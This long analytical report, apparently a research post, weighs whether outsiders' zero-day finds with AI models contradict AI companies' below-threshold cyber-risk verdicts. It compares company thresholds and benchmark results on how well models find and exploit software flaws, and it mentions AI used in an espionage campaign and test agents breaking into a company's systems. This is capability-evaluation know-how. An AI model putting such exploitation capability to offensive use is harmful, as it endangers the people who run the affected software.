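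By then there was already some evidence of models working on live networks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recount Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, including moving through networks and taking data. Heelan also mentions Anthropic's report, but concludes only that organisations are trying to get this to work. The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and human operators still had some part in the campaign. Even so, the finding makes it hard to claim that models in general can't work on live networks, so a developer has to show that its particular model can't.

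Heelan's work with o3 in 2025 didn't meet the second of his two conditions, because he had to read the reports himself. By January 2026 he was crediting the QuickJS flaw to a "vulnerability discovery agent" built on Opus 4.5, although he doesn't say in that post how much he steered it. The argument about expert help therefore supports OpenAI's verdict on o3 much better than it would support a similar verdict on a 2026 model.

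### How much better discovery changes an attack's chances

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common measure for comparing the thresholds of different companies, and they chose expected harm. For each kind of attack they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For example, they suppose that criminals try to steal account details by phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) 80 million times a year, succeed one time in ten, and do $10,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is then $80 billion a year. A model's uplift is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. On this view, as in the defenders' point about uplift, skill at finding flaws matters only if it changes the number of attempts, the success rate, or the damage per success.

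If an attacker must get through several stages, his chance of success is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second given that he passed the first, and so on. The chances combine differently for initial access, because he needs only one way in. If phishing succeeds with probability *a* and exploiting a software flaw succeeds with probability *v*, and the two are independent, he gets in with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*).

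Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 probability of getting in through phishing, a 0.1 probability of getting in through a software flaw, and a 0.1 probability of getting through all the later stages. His chance of first access is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, and his chance of completing the attack is 0.037. The table shows what happens when a model raises the probability of getting in through a flaw to 0.9, and how the result changes if phishing already works very well or doesn't work at all.

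| Phishing | Flaw route | First access | Whole attack | Gain from better flaw route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.037 | |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.093 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 9 times |

The later stages are equally hard in every row, yet the same improvement makes an attack from 9% to nine times more likely to succeed. The later stages don't affect the relative increase because they multiply the chance of success by the same amount before and after the improvement. If they succeeded only one time in a thousand, the chance in the first case would rise from 0.00037 to 0.00093, still a factor of 2.5.

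This undermines the simplest version of the reply, that finding flaws can't matter much because the rest of the attack is so difficult. In this model, the proportional effect of better discovery depends on how good the attacker's other ways in are. Defenders of the verdicts should argue instead that better discovery adds little where attackers can already get in by phishing or with stolen passwords. They would need evidence from outside the model to support that claim.

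If a model is weak at the later stages, the absolute chance of a complete attack is still small, and a company that cares about absolute harm may reasonably decide that a rise from 0.00037 to 0.00093 is tolerable. If one necessary stage is impossible, the chance stays at zero however good the model is at discovery. But this defence of the verdict depends on the later stages staying hard, so the company would have to keep testing whether they do.

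The example also overstates the effect of the finds, because it treats the flaw route as a single step. An attacker has to find a flaw in software the target runs, write an exploit, and get it to work on the target. Suppose the original 0.1 came from a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw and a 0.5 chance of managing the rest. A model that always finds a flaw but doesn't help with the rest raises the route's chance of success only to 0.5. The chance of first access then rises to 0.65 and that of the whole attack to 0.065, so the gain falls from 2.5 times to about 1.8. A missing exploit therefore reduces the relative gain from a find, which a difficult later stage doesn't do.

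Anterola and colleagues give illustrative probabilities for each stage of an attack. For attacks that use zero-days against hardened organisations, they put first access at 0.2, lower than any other stage, and success of the whole attack at 0.014. An attacker who could always get in would be five times as likely to succeed. For taking over an ordinary company's network, they put first access at 0.6, so guaranteed access would raise the chance of success by only two-thirds. If those numbers are roughly right, finding zero-days matters most against well-defended targets, where phishing and old flaws are least likely to work. OpenAI's thresholds are largely about such targets, which is a problem for those defending the below-threshold verdicts.

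However, these values are weak evidence, because Anterola and colleagues say they assumed them to illustrate the method. They also acknowledge that their figure for taking over a company's network, 0.084, is about one-seventh of the success rate they take from a simulated network.

The same caution applies to numbers that would support the defenders' case. The paper also estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in extra yearly harm, with only $0.06 billion of it from zero-day attacks on hardened organisations. But the smaller figure depends on the assumption that the newcomers whom AI draws into such attacks would almost always fail.

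### How real intrusions begin

The effect of better discovery may depend on what other ways in attackers have. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. This method overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years.

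Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, arrives at nearly the same share from its own cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives this breakdown for 2025, counting only the investigations in which staff could identify the way in:

| Way in | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | 10% |
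| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Compromised websites and malicious adverts | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| Compromise of another company, such as a supplier | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

So about two-thirds of intrusions begin with something other than an exploit, which supports the defenders' claim that attackers have plenty of alternatives. But exploits are the largest single route in both sets of figures, so real intrusions don't look much like the case in which phishing nearly always works and better discovery adds only 9%.

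These shares describe how successful intrusions began, not how likely each method was to succeed when tried, so they are not the probabilities in the worked example. But they do suggest, as a rough estimate, that if attackers doubled their intrusions through flaws and nothing else changed, total intrusions would rise by about a third.

A third is probably too high an estimate for the effect of finding new flaws. Attackers often use old ones, and when they can, they have little need for a model that finds new ones. Mandiant counts any flaw with a number in the public catalogue, whether or not a fix existed when the attacker used it. The law firm Mintz, in *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), describes the flaws behind Verizon's 31% as known vulnerabilities. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to companies falling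 behind on installing fixes than to attackers getting help from AI.

Zero-days aren't a negligible part of the total either. Mandiant reports that the flaws its investigators most often saw exploited in 2025 were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before a fix existed, and six more used it afterwards. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes in his summary of *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation now begins, on average, an estimated seven days before the fix comes out. How much the defenders can claim here depends on the share of all intrusions that start with a zero-day, which none of these sources gives.

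How often attackers use the other routes also varies by target. Exploits accounted for only 6% of Mandiant's cloud break-in cases and voice phishing for 23%, according to SecurityWeek. Getting better at finding vulnerabilities would presumably help attackers less there than against a company that runs an old web server.

Real cases also show that the number of stages between a flaw and serious damage depends heavily on which program has the flaw. After attackers used the SAP flaw, Mandiant saw them set up a foothold and look around but did not see them go further, as the defenders would predict. With the Oracle flaw, attackers stole documents from companies' business software and then demanded money. They had little left to do once they were in, because the vulnerable program itself held the valuable data.

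Attackers also divide the work. Kutscher describes criminals who specialise in getting in and then pass the access to others, who carry out the ransomware attack or the theft. The median time between first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A criminal who could only find and exploit flaws could still find partners for the rest, which weakens the argument that skill at one stage is of little use. But a market in ready-made access also lets many attackers get in without finding any flaws themselves, which lowers the uplift a model gives them.

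### Whether cheap discovery means more attacks

The worked example covers only the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Critics of the verdicts can object that a model that makes discovery easier may also increase the number of attempts, and that expected harm rises in proportion. In the case that most favours defenders of the verdicts, phishing already works 90% of the time and better discovery raises the chance of success by 9%. If easier discovery also leads to ten times as many attempts, expected harm rises nearly elevenfold.

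Anterola and colleagues treat the extra attacks that AI makes possible as a fraction of the attacks people already carry out. They concede that this probably gives too low a figure for AI systems that operate on their own, because the number of attacks could then depend on what the systems can do rather than on the number of criminals. Discovery multiplies attacks further because one flaw in a popular program exposes everyone who runs it. A working exploit can be reused until users install a fix, whereas an attacker who phishes one company has to start again with the next.

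The defenders have a fair answer for the record up to 2025. Mandiant says it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. Its figures stop in December 2025, so they don't cover the stronger models released since.

They can also point to the kind of harm the thresholds cover. Nearly three-quarters of the extra harm in Anterola and colleagues' calculation comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Thousands more such incidents could add up to an enormous yearly loss without any one of them being catastrophic. A company whose threshold covers only catastrophic incidents could regard all of that harm as outside its verdict.

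The difficulty of the later stages is harder to use as a defense under OpenAI's High threshold, because a model reaches that threshold by removing bottlenecks to "scaling" cyber operations, and scaling is largely a matter of how many attacks people can carry out. That difficulty affects whether an attack succeeds, but it doesn't settle how many attacks the model makes possible. For o3, a stronger defense of the below-threshold verdict is that discovery took a lot of expert time, given how many false reports Heelan had to read. If an attacker had used the model as he did, the shortage of experts to read its output would have limited the number of attacks long before a shortage of targets did.

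## Which company thresholds count vulnerability discovery

Whether a single zero-day find can contradict a below-threshold verdict depends on how the company worded its threshold. Defenders of these verdicts assume that the thresholds concern whole attacks, or the help a model gives attackers, and that a single find falls outside them. But if a threshold counts vulnerability discovery itself, an outsider's find could contradict the verdict, however hard the rest of an attack is. OpenAI's threshold needs the closest reading because it includes discovery but combines it with other requirements.

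### Whether OpenAI has changed its thresholds

OpenAI published its thresholds in April 2025. In August 2026, it said it would "evolve" the framework that contains them, after its agents in a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes changes to monitoring, alignment training and the isolation of its research computers, but gives no new cyber thresholds.

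OpenAI's thresholds of April 2025 appear to be still in force in December 2026. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it restated both Critical conditions in the 2025 wording. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. A Russian-language news report, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, explained that rating in terms that match the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes new steps such as safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use. Those steps affect how OpenAI handles a model, not which models count as High or Critical.

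### What a find would need to reach High

One of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold is by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model would seem to qualify if, without help, it found flaws in copies of popular programs on a researcher's own machine and wrote working exploits for them, even if it never entered anyone's network. So the defenders are wrong about OpenAI if they mean that only whole operations count.

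A find alone isn't enough to meet the threshold by this route, which also requires exploitation. Heelan's kernel find and the *CyberGym* crashes don't include exploitation. MacPherson's source-code flaw comes closest to meeting that requirement.

The model also has to automate the work. OpenAI doesn't say how much human help automation allows, but somebody presumably has to start the program and choose a target. Heelan did much more than that. The autonomous systems in DARPA's contest met this condition, but their task was to find and patch flaws, not to exploit them.

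Heelan's QuickJS experiment of January 2026 is probably the closest to a complete demonstration with a model below High. Agents built on GPT-5.2 wrote working exploits before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, in February. But an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, so GPT-5.2 had shown only the exploitation half of the requirement. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could have done both, though a critic could reasonably suspect it. QuickJS is also a much less valuable target than a major browser's JavaScript engine.

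The value of the target matters because the flaws have to be "operationally relevant", and OpenAI's tests give some idea of what it means by that. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in 2026, OpenAI lists two tests for the High threshold: a set of CTFs and a benchmark called CVE-Bench. In CVE-Bench, the model has to find and exploit flaws in real web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI gives it neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so it has to probe the application from outside.

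The flaws in CVE-Bench are already public, and OpenAI's security staff consider them relatively straightforward. OpenAI measures how consistently the model can exploit them, so it runs each challenge three times and reports the average success rate instead of the best attempt. It says consistency matters because a consistent model is cheaper to use and may evade defences that detect large numbers of attempts.

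The kernel flaw that Heelan found with o3 was probably harder to find than anything in CVE-Bench, but o3 reported it only rarely. A model could match that result and still be poor at the reliable, ordinary break-ins that OpenAI measures. A model could also reach OpenAI's High threshold without finding a single zero-day.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "automated vulnerability discovery" by itself as one way a model could increase the impact of attacks, but joins discovery to exploitation when it divides models into tiers. The lowest tier covers help with known attack methods. The next requires the model to remove bottlenecks, and OpenAI's examples at that level include technical novelty in discovering and exploiting flaws. An expert who finds one zero-day with a model's help has gone beyond known methods without automating anything, so neither tier's description fits. Critics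 can cite the framework as some support for the claim that such finds matter, but not for the claim that they put a model in the higher tier.

### A looser description of High

OpenAI has also described High in a way that comes closer to covering assisted work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) describes a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

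The second alternative doesn't mention automation, so on a natural reading, a model could qualify as High by giving enough help to an expert attacker who stayed in charge throughout. The first alternative doesn't explicitly require automation either, but it does require a finished exploit.

React's maintainers published MacPherson's finds the next day. The finds fit the looser description better than they fit the framework, but still not well, because he was studying his own test copy rather than carrying out an intrusion. The source-code flaw is the best candidate for a working remote exploit, but whether an ordinary React server counts as well defended is a separate question.

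The December description probably shouldn't count for much in judging a verdict, because it appears in a post about safeguards and OpenAI went back to the framework's wording when it classified GPT-5.6. But someone who read only the December post could reasonably think that OpenAI had ruled out more than it had.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the 2025 framework came out, calls the High cyber threshold vague and questions the word "automating". It points out that models might massively boost human hackers before being able to automate the work, which would be frightening in itself. The commentary also considers misuse of cyber models relatively low-stakes when OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light first and OpenAI could then withdraw the model.

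### What a find would need to reach Critical

A single find falls much further short of Critical, whose first route requires working zero-day exploits of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. This route also requires discovery, since nobody can exploit an unknown flaw before finding it.

A model can find high-impact zero-days and still fall below OpenAI's Critical threshold. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, OpenAI treated Sol as High but ruled out Critical. The card also reports that Irregular had used Sol to find high-impact zero-days in widely used systems. One let database users with read-only permission change and delete any data. Another let a malicious app on a common mobile operating system read other apps' private data.

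Irregular found these flaws with FrontierCyber, a benchmark that asks models to discover and exploit zero-days in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges:

| Difficulty | Solved | Attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 44 | 11% |
| Medium | 10 | 77 | 12% |
| Hard | 4 | 67 | 5% |
| Elite | 0 | 9 | 0% |

OpenAI knew of these results when it published the verdict and evidently did not think they contradicted it, which is evidence of what the company means by Critical. If an outsider later found one more flaw of the same kind, it would add to findings that OpenAI had already judged insufficient for Critical.

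OpenAI based the verdict mainly on its own test, VulnLMP. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of hardened, widely deployed programs, including browsers, and enough computing power to follow many leads at once for days. It treated crashes as leads rather than proof of success, and wanted reproducible evidence, controlled by a separate checking program, that a flaw gave an attacker some advantage.

Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained enough control to read or alter off-limits memory, or to redirect what the program did next. But it never produced a complete working exploit for a real target on its own. OpenAI attributes this mostly to poor judgement in developing exploits, such as failing to pick out the leads that deserved more work. It also states that Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the tested programs "in standard configurations".

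Because of that last qualification, an exploit that works only when the owner has switched on an unusual option may not count as evidence against such a verdict. It would probably also be unclear whether a flaw like Heelan's counts, because it was in a file-sharing component that many Linux machines never use.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security researchers, illustrates this even better. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. An attacker could chain the two to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. They also reported serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and an operating-system kernel. Yet OpenAI rated this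 model High, as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* notes, so finding a chainable pair of flaws in one of the world's most carefully defended programs was not enough for a Critical rating, at least with researchers involved.

### How OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra

OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold, but the evidence it published is narrower than the wording might suggest. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In a separate test on recently published V8 flaws, Astra found two more zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, although finding new flaws was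 not part of the task.

In these examples, Astra went well beyond finding vulnerabilities and built working exploits. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and experts led the assessments. OpenAI says it also relied on other tests and on the investigation as a whole, so it may have had evidence from more systems than it described. Otherwise, it must have inferred from a few very hard targets that Astra could exploit many others. That inference is sensible, because a model that can break a hardened browser can probably break a lot of weaker software.

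Critics could use the same inference in the other direction. If an outsider got a model with a below-Critical verdict to produce full exploit chains against a browser and an operating system, OpenAI could hardly reply that two systems are too few to count as many. It would have to argue that the outsider contributed too much. That argument would be harder to make than the framework suggests, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step". That description allows a person to set the goal and check the results afterwards, which a strict ban on human intervention might not.

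The later results for GPT-6 Cyber come closer to the scale that the wording implies. OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. NDTV reports that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The researchers also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rates this model Critical, so none of these results contradicts a below-threshold verdict.

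The Firefox result involves many finds in a single hardened program. Read literally, the first Critical route would exclude even 81 such finds if nobody had turned them into exploits. An evaluator who saw that many would have good reason to suspect that the model could do more, and to test immediately whether it could produce exploits. The evaluator would be relying on a judgement about how discovery and exploitation are related, rather than on the text of the threshold.

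An isolated find falls even further short of the second Critical route, a novel end-to-end attack. Such an attack could include a zero-day but would not require one.

### Thresholds at other companies

The other companies' thresholds compared here date mostly from 2025. Companies often replace the documents that set them, so the comparison is a better guide to how thresholds can be written than to which ones applied to each company in December 2026.

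The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closest to what the defenders assume. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold doesn't mention vulnerability discovery, so a find matters only as evidence of uplift. It could be decent evidence, since Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind count finding a zero-day among the most difficult parts of the attacks that need one. But a critic would have to show how much harm the easier discovery adds.

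Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 similarly focuses on significant uplift to people attempting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A flaw in a power station control system would be more relevant to such uplift than a flaw in a diagramming program, even if the second took more skill to find.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, departs furthest from the defenders' assumption. Its threshold explicitly covers a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate developing and using exploits for them. A recent graduate's find, made with a model's help, would meet only the discovery half of that threshold. Heelan's find would count for less, because he is an expert and the threshold concerns help for moderately skilled people.

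Meta combined both approaches in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework*. The outcomes it wanted to prevent included the automated takeover of a well-protected company network and the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could find and fix them. The second resembles OpenAI's vulnerability criterion but adds the condition about timing. An outsider who reports a flaw found by a model and waits for the fix has provided evidence of the model's skill, but hasn't shown that the model would find and exploit the flaw before defenders could fix it.

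xAI's framework of August 2025 relied heavily on whether the released system refuses dangerous requests. Under a limit of that kind, a find mainly raises the question of whether the system should have answered. It says little about whether the underlying model is above or below a level of ability.

Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has had no formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2, from 2025, named cyber operations as an area to investigate and gave the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits as an example of what worried the company, but it set no level at which extra safeguards became compulsory. Version 3.0, from February 2026, appears to drop the category.

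A zero-day that an outsider finds with an Anthropic model therefore can't show that the company put the model on the wrong side of a cyber threshold, but it can contradict what Anthropic writes about the model in a system card. If the company stated that a model could not find unknown flaws in real software, one confirmed find would refute that statement. If it stated only that the model posed no catastrophic cyber risk, a critic would face much the same argument about harm as with DeepMind. The LessWrong commenter who claimed to have found zero-days with Claude Sonnet 4 would need to produce the flaws and identify the statement they contradict.

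| Company and threshold | Wording in brief | Names discovery? | Requires exploitation? | Requires automation? | Find that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (vulnerability route) | automates finding and exploiting relevant flaws | yes | yes | yes | useful flaws that the model finds and exploits with little help |
| OpenAI, Critical (zero-day route) | working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems | yes, as "identify" | yes | yes, no human intervention | full exploit chains against several hardened systems |
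| Google DeepMind, 2025 | uplift that adds severe expected harm | no | not by name | no | one that shows a large increase in likely harm |
| Microsoft, 2025 | significant uplift to highly destructive attacks | no | not by name | no | one in a system whose failure would be very damaging |
| Amazon, 2025 | helps moderately skilled people find and exploit new, valuable flaws | yes | yes | yes, for exploits | one by a non-expert, followed by automated exploitation |
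| Meta, 2025 (zero-day outcome) | automated finding and reliable exploitation before a fix | yes | yes | yes | critical flaws exploited reliably before defenders react |
| xAI, 2025 | limits on answering dangerous requests | no | no | no | one the system should have refused to help with |
| Anthropic | no formal cyber threshold | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | one that contradicts a specific statement in a system card |

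None of these thresholds treats a lone find as sufficient, so the defenders are right on that point. But thresholds don't all concern only whole operations or uplift, because OpenAI, Amazon and Meta each include vulnerability discovery in theirs. For those companies, a critic doesn't need to show that the model can move through a defended network or steal anything. A working exploit in important software, produced with little enough human help, would provide much of the evidence needed, and repeating the feat on other targets would provide most of the rest.

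## How far finding a flaw is from completing an attack

Finding a single zero-day doesn't meet any company's threshold, but it could still be good indirect evidence that a model does. If models that can find a flaw can usually also exploit it and finish the attack, an outsider's zero-day report gives the developer good reason to doubt its below-threshold verdict. The report is much weaker evidence if a model can be good at one stage and bad at the next. In 2026, researchers tested several models at more than one stage, so we can compare how the same model did at each.

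### Exploits for a small program

The QuickJS experiment of January 2026 is the best public evidence that a model below OpenAI's High threshold could write exploits. Heelan gave his Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 agents six scenarios with different goals (for example, writing a file or connecting back to the attacker's machine) and defences. The flaw was new, so the agents had no published exploit to copy. He ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens (fragments of words) per run.

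The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, in most cases within an hour. A full 30-million-token run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. GPT-5.2 needed just over three hours and 50 million tokens to solve the hardest scenario, which had a sandbox and several other protections enabled. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and estimates that the true cost was closer to $150.

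OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.2 High, and it placed the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex below that level. The QuickJS exploits therefore bear more directly on the exploitation half of OpenAI's vulnerability route than any discovery of a flaw without an exploit, including the kernel flaw o3 found.

In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says it treated even that model as High only as a precaution, with no "definitive evidence" that it reached the threshold. If OpenAI's staff knew of Heelan's results by then, they apparently did not think exploits for a program like QuickJS were enough to show that a model had reached it.

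Heelan gives them some support. He warns that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. He expects models to manage the bigger engines now or soon, but says nobody can be certain without running them on those engines and seeing them succeed. He also points out that the agents used known gaps in the defences and didn't find a new, general way to defeat any of them. This second caveat matters less, because human exploit writers normally do the same.

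He ends his post by asking AI companies to run their agents against hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel with an enormous token budget, and to publish the number of exploits even if it is zero.

### Many finds and two exploits in Firefox

Anthropic published something close to this soon afterwards, though the work was done on a small budget. In February 2026, its researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, search Firefox for unknown flaws. Anthropic reports that the model found its first one after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Over two weeks, the researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files of code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The model had found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity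 flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

According to InfoQ (2026), Mozilla's Grinstead and Holler said the model found many bugs that decades of fuzzing and regular security reviews had missed. They think other widely used software probably contains a large backlog of bugs that models can now find.

Opus 4.6 was far worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic's researchers gave it the flaws they had reported and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox and some other protections, so Firefox's normal defences would have contained them. Anthropic concluded that finding these flaws was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them.

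This is probably the strongest single result in support of the below-threshold verdicts. The model found 22 new flaws in a major browser but could exploit few, if any, of them, although a critic might reasonably have expected it to exploit many.

The contrast with QuickJS suggests that the difficulty of the target matters at least as much as the stage of the attack. Opus 4.5, the older model, wrote exploits in four of Heelan's six scenarios, while its successor almost always failed on Firefox. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different rules, but any inference from a find to an exploit should still account for how well protected the software is. A flaw in a small program with few protections is more likely to lead to an exploit than one in a browser, though it is less likely to worry the companies that set the thresholds.

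### How Mythos Preview narrowed the gap

Anthropic predicted in its Firefox post that the wide gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them would not last very long. The next month, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that when Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment, the new model produced working exploits 181 times. In another 29 attempts, it gained partial control of the processor's state, an important step towards a working exploit. The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws, since Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports.

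Anthropic also runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run achieves from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of what the program does next. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two benchmarks led by university researchers. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Both benchmarks give the model information about a flaw that the software's maintainers have already fixed, so they test exploitation almost in isolation.

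| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source projects: crashes at levels 1 and 2 | roughly 250 | 595 |
| Open-source projects: full control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

The number of minor crashes, the table's closest measure of discovery, little more than doubled. ExploitGym exploits rose tenfold, and two other rows went from no successes to at least ten. So exploitation improved much more than discovery between these two models, and a count of finds alone would not have shown most of the change.

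Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards an exploit. Mythos Preview was the only model that could run arbitrary code under the standard setup, although another model did so on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks and has an interest in the result, although ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. The ExploitGym runs also had the main security protections switched off. However, ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws can lead to a full exploit, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, and Opus 4.6 under 3%.

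Even Mythos Preview often found flaws it could not exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe one in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The flaw could let a customer corrupt the host's memory, but the model could not produce a working exploit for it. They also report a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that they think would be hard for anyone to exploit. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, but they don't describe a way to use it to take control of the machine.

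The need for human experts also fell. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a way to run code remotely, left it overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. In the o3 case in May 2025, Heelan chose the code and read the reports, and nobody wrote an exploit, so the find gave no good reason to infer that o3 could exploit flaws without an expert. If the engineers' results are typical, an outsider's find with a model at Mythos Preview's level is much better evidence that the model can.

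### When finding is harder than exploiting

So far, models have been worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In early 2026, the security company Forescout gave eight models two small exercises in spotting a vulnerability and two in writing an exploit. All eight spotted both vulnerabilities, but only four wrote the easier exploit and two wrote the harder one.

Forescout then gave the models an old version of OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers had already found serious flaws in this version by hand, and they removed the easy ones before the test. A model succeeded if, in any of five runs, it found at least one real flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely.

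| Model | Easier exploit | Harder exploit | Real flaw in OpenNDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | yes | yes, in 3 of 5 runs |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | yes | no | yes, in 1 run |
| Kimi K2.5 | yes | yes | no |
| GLM-5 | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | no | not attempted | yes, in 1 run |
| Qwen3.5 | no | not attempted | no |
| MiniMax M2.5 | no | not attempted | no |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | refused | refused | no |

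Kimi K2.5 wrote both exploits but reported only false flaws in OpenNDS. DeepSeek v3.2 found a real flaw there but failed at the easier exploit. The exercises were simple and five runs is a small sample, so this table isn't a sound basis for ranking the models. But it does show that neither skill guarantees the other.

GPT-5.3-Codex refused to write exploits, so its result doesn't show that it couldn't. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High, yet it found no qualifying flaw in OpenNDS in any run, while Opus 4.6 found one that Forescout's own researchers had missed. Neither finding a flaw nor failing to find one shows, by itself, which side of a threshold a model is on.

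### How much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws

The flaws Mythos Preview found attracted far more attention than the exploits it built, and many people took them as a sign of a leap in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and was more confident that the exploits showed a leap. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

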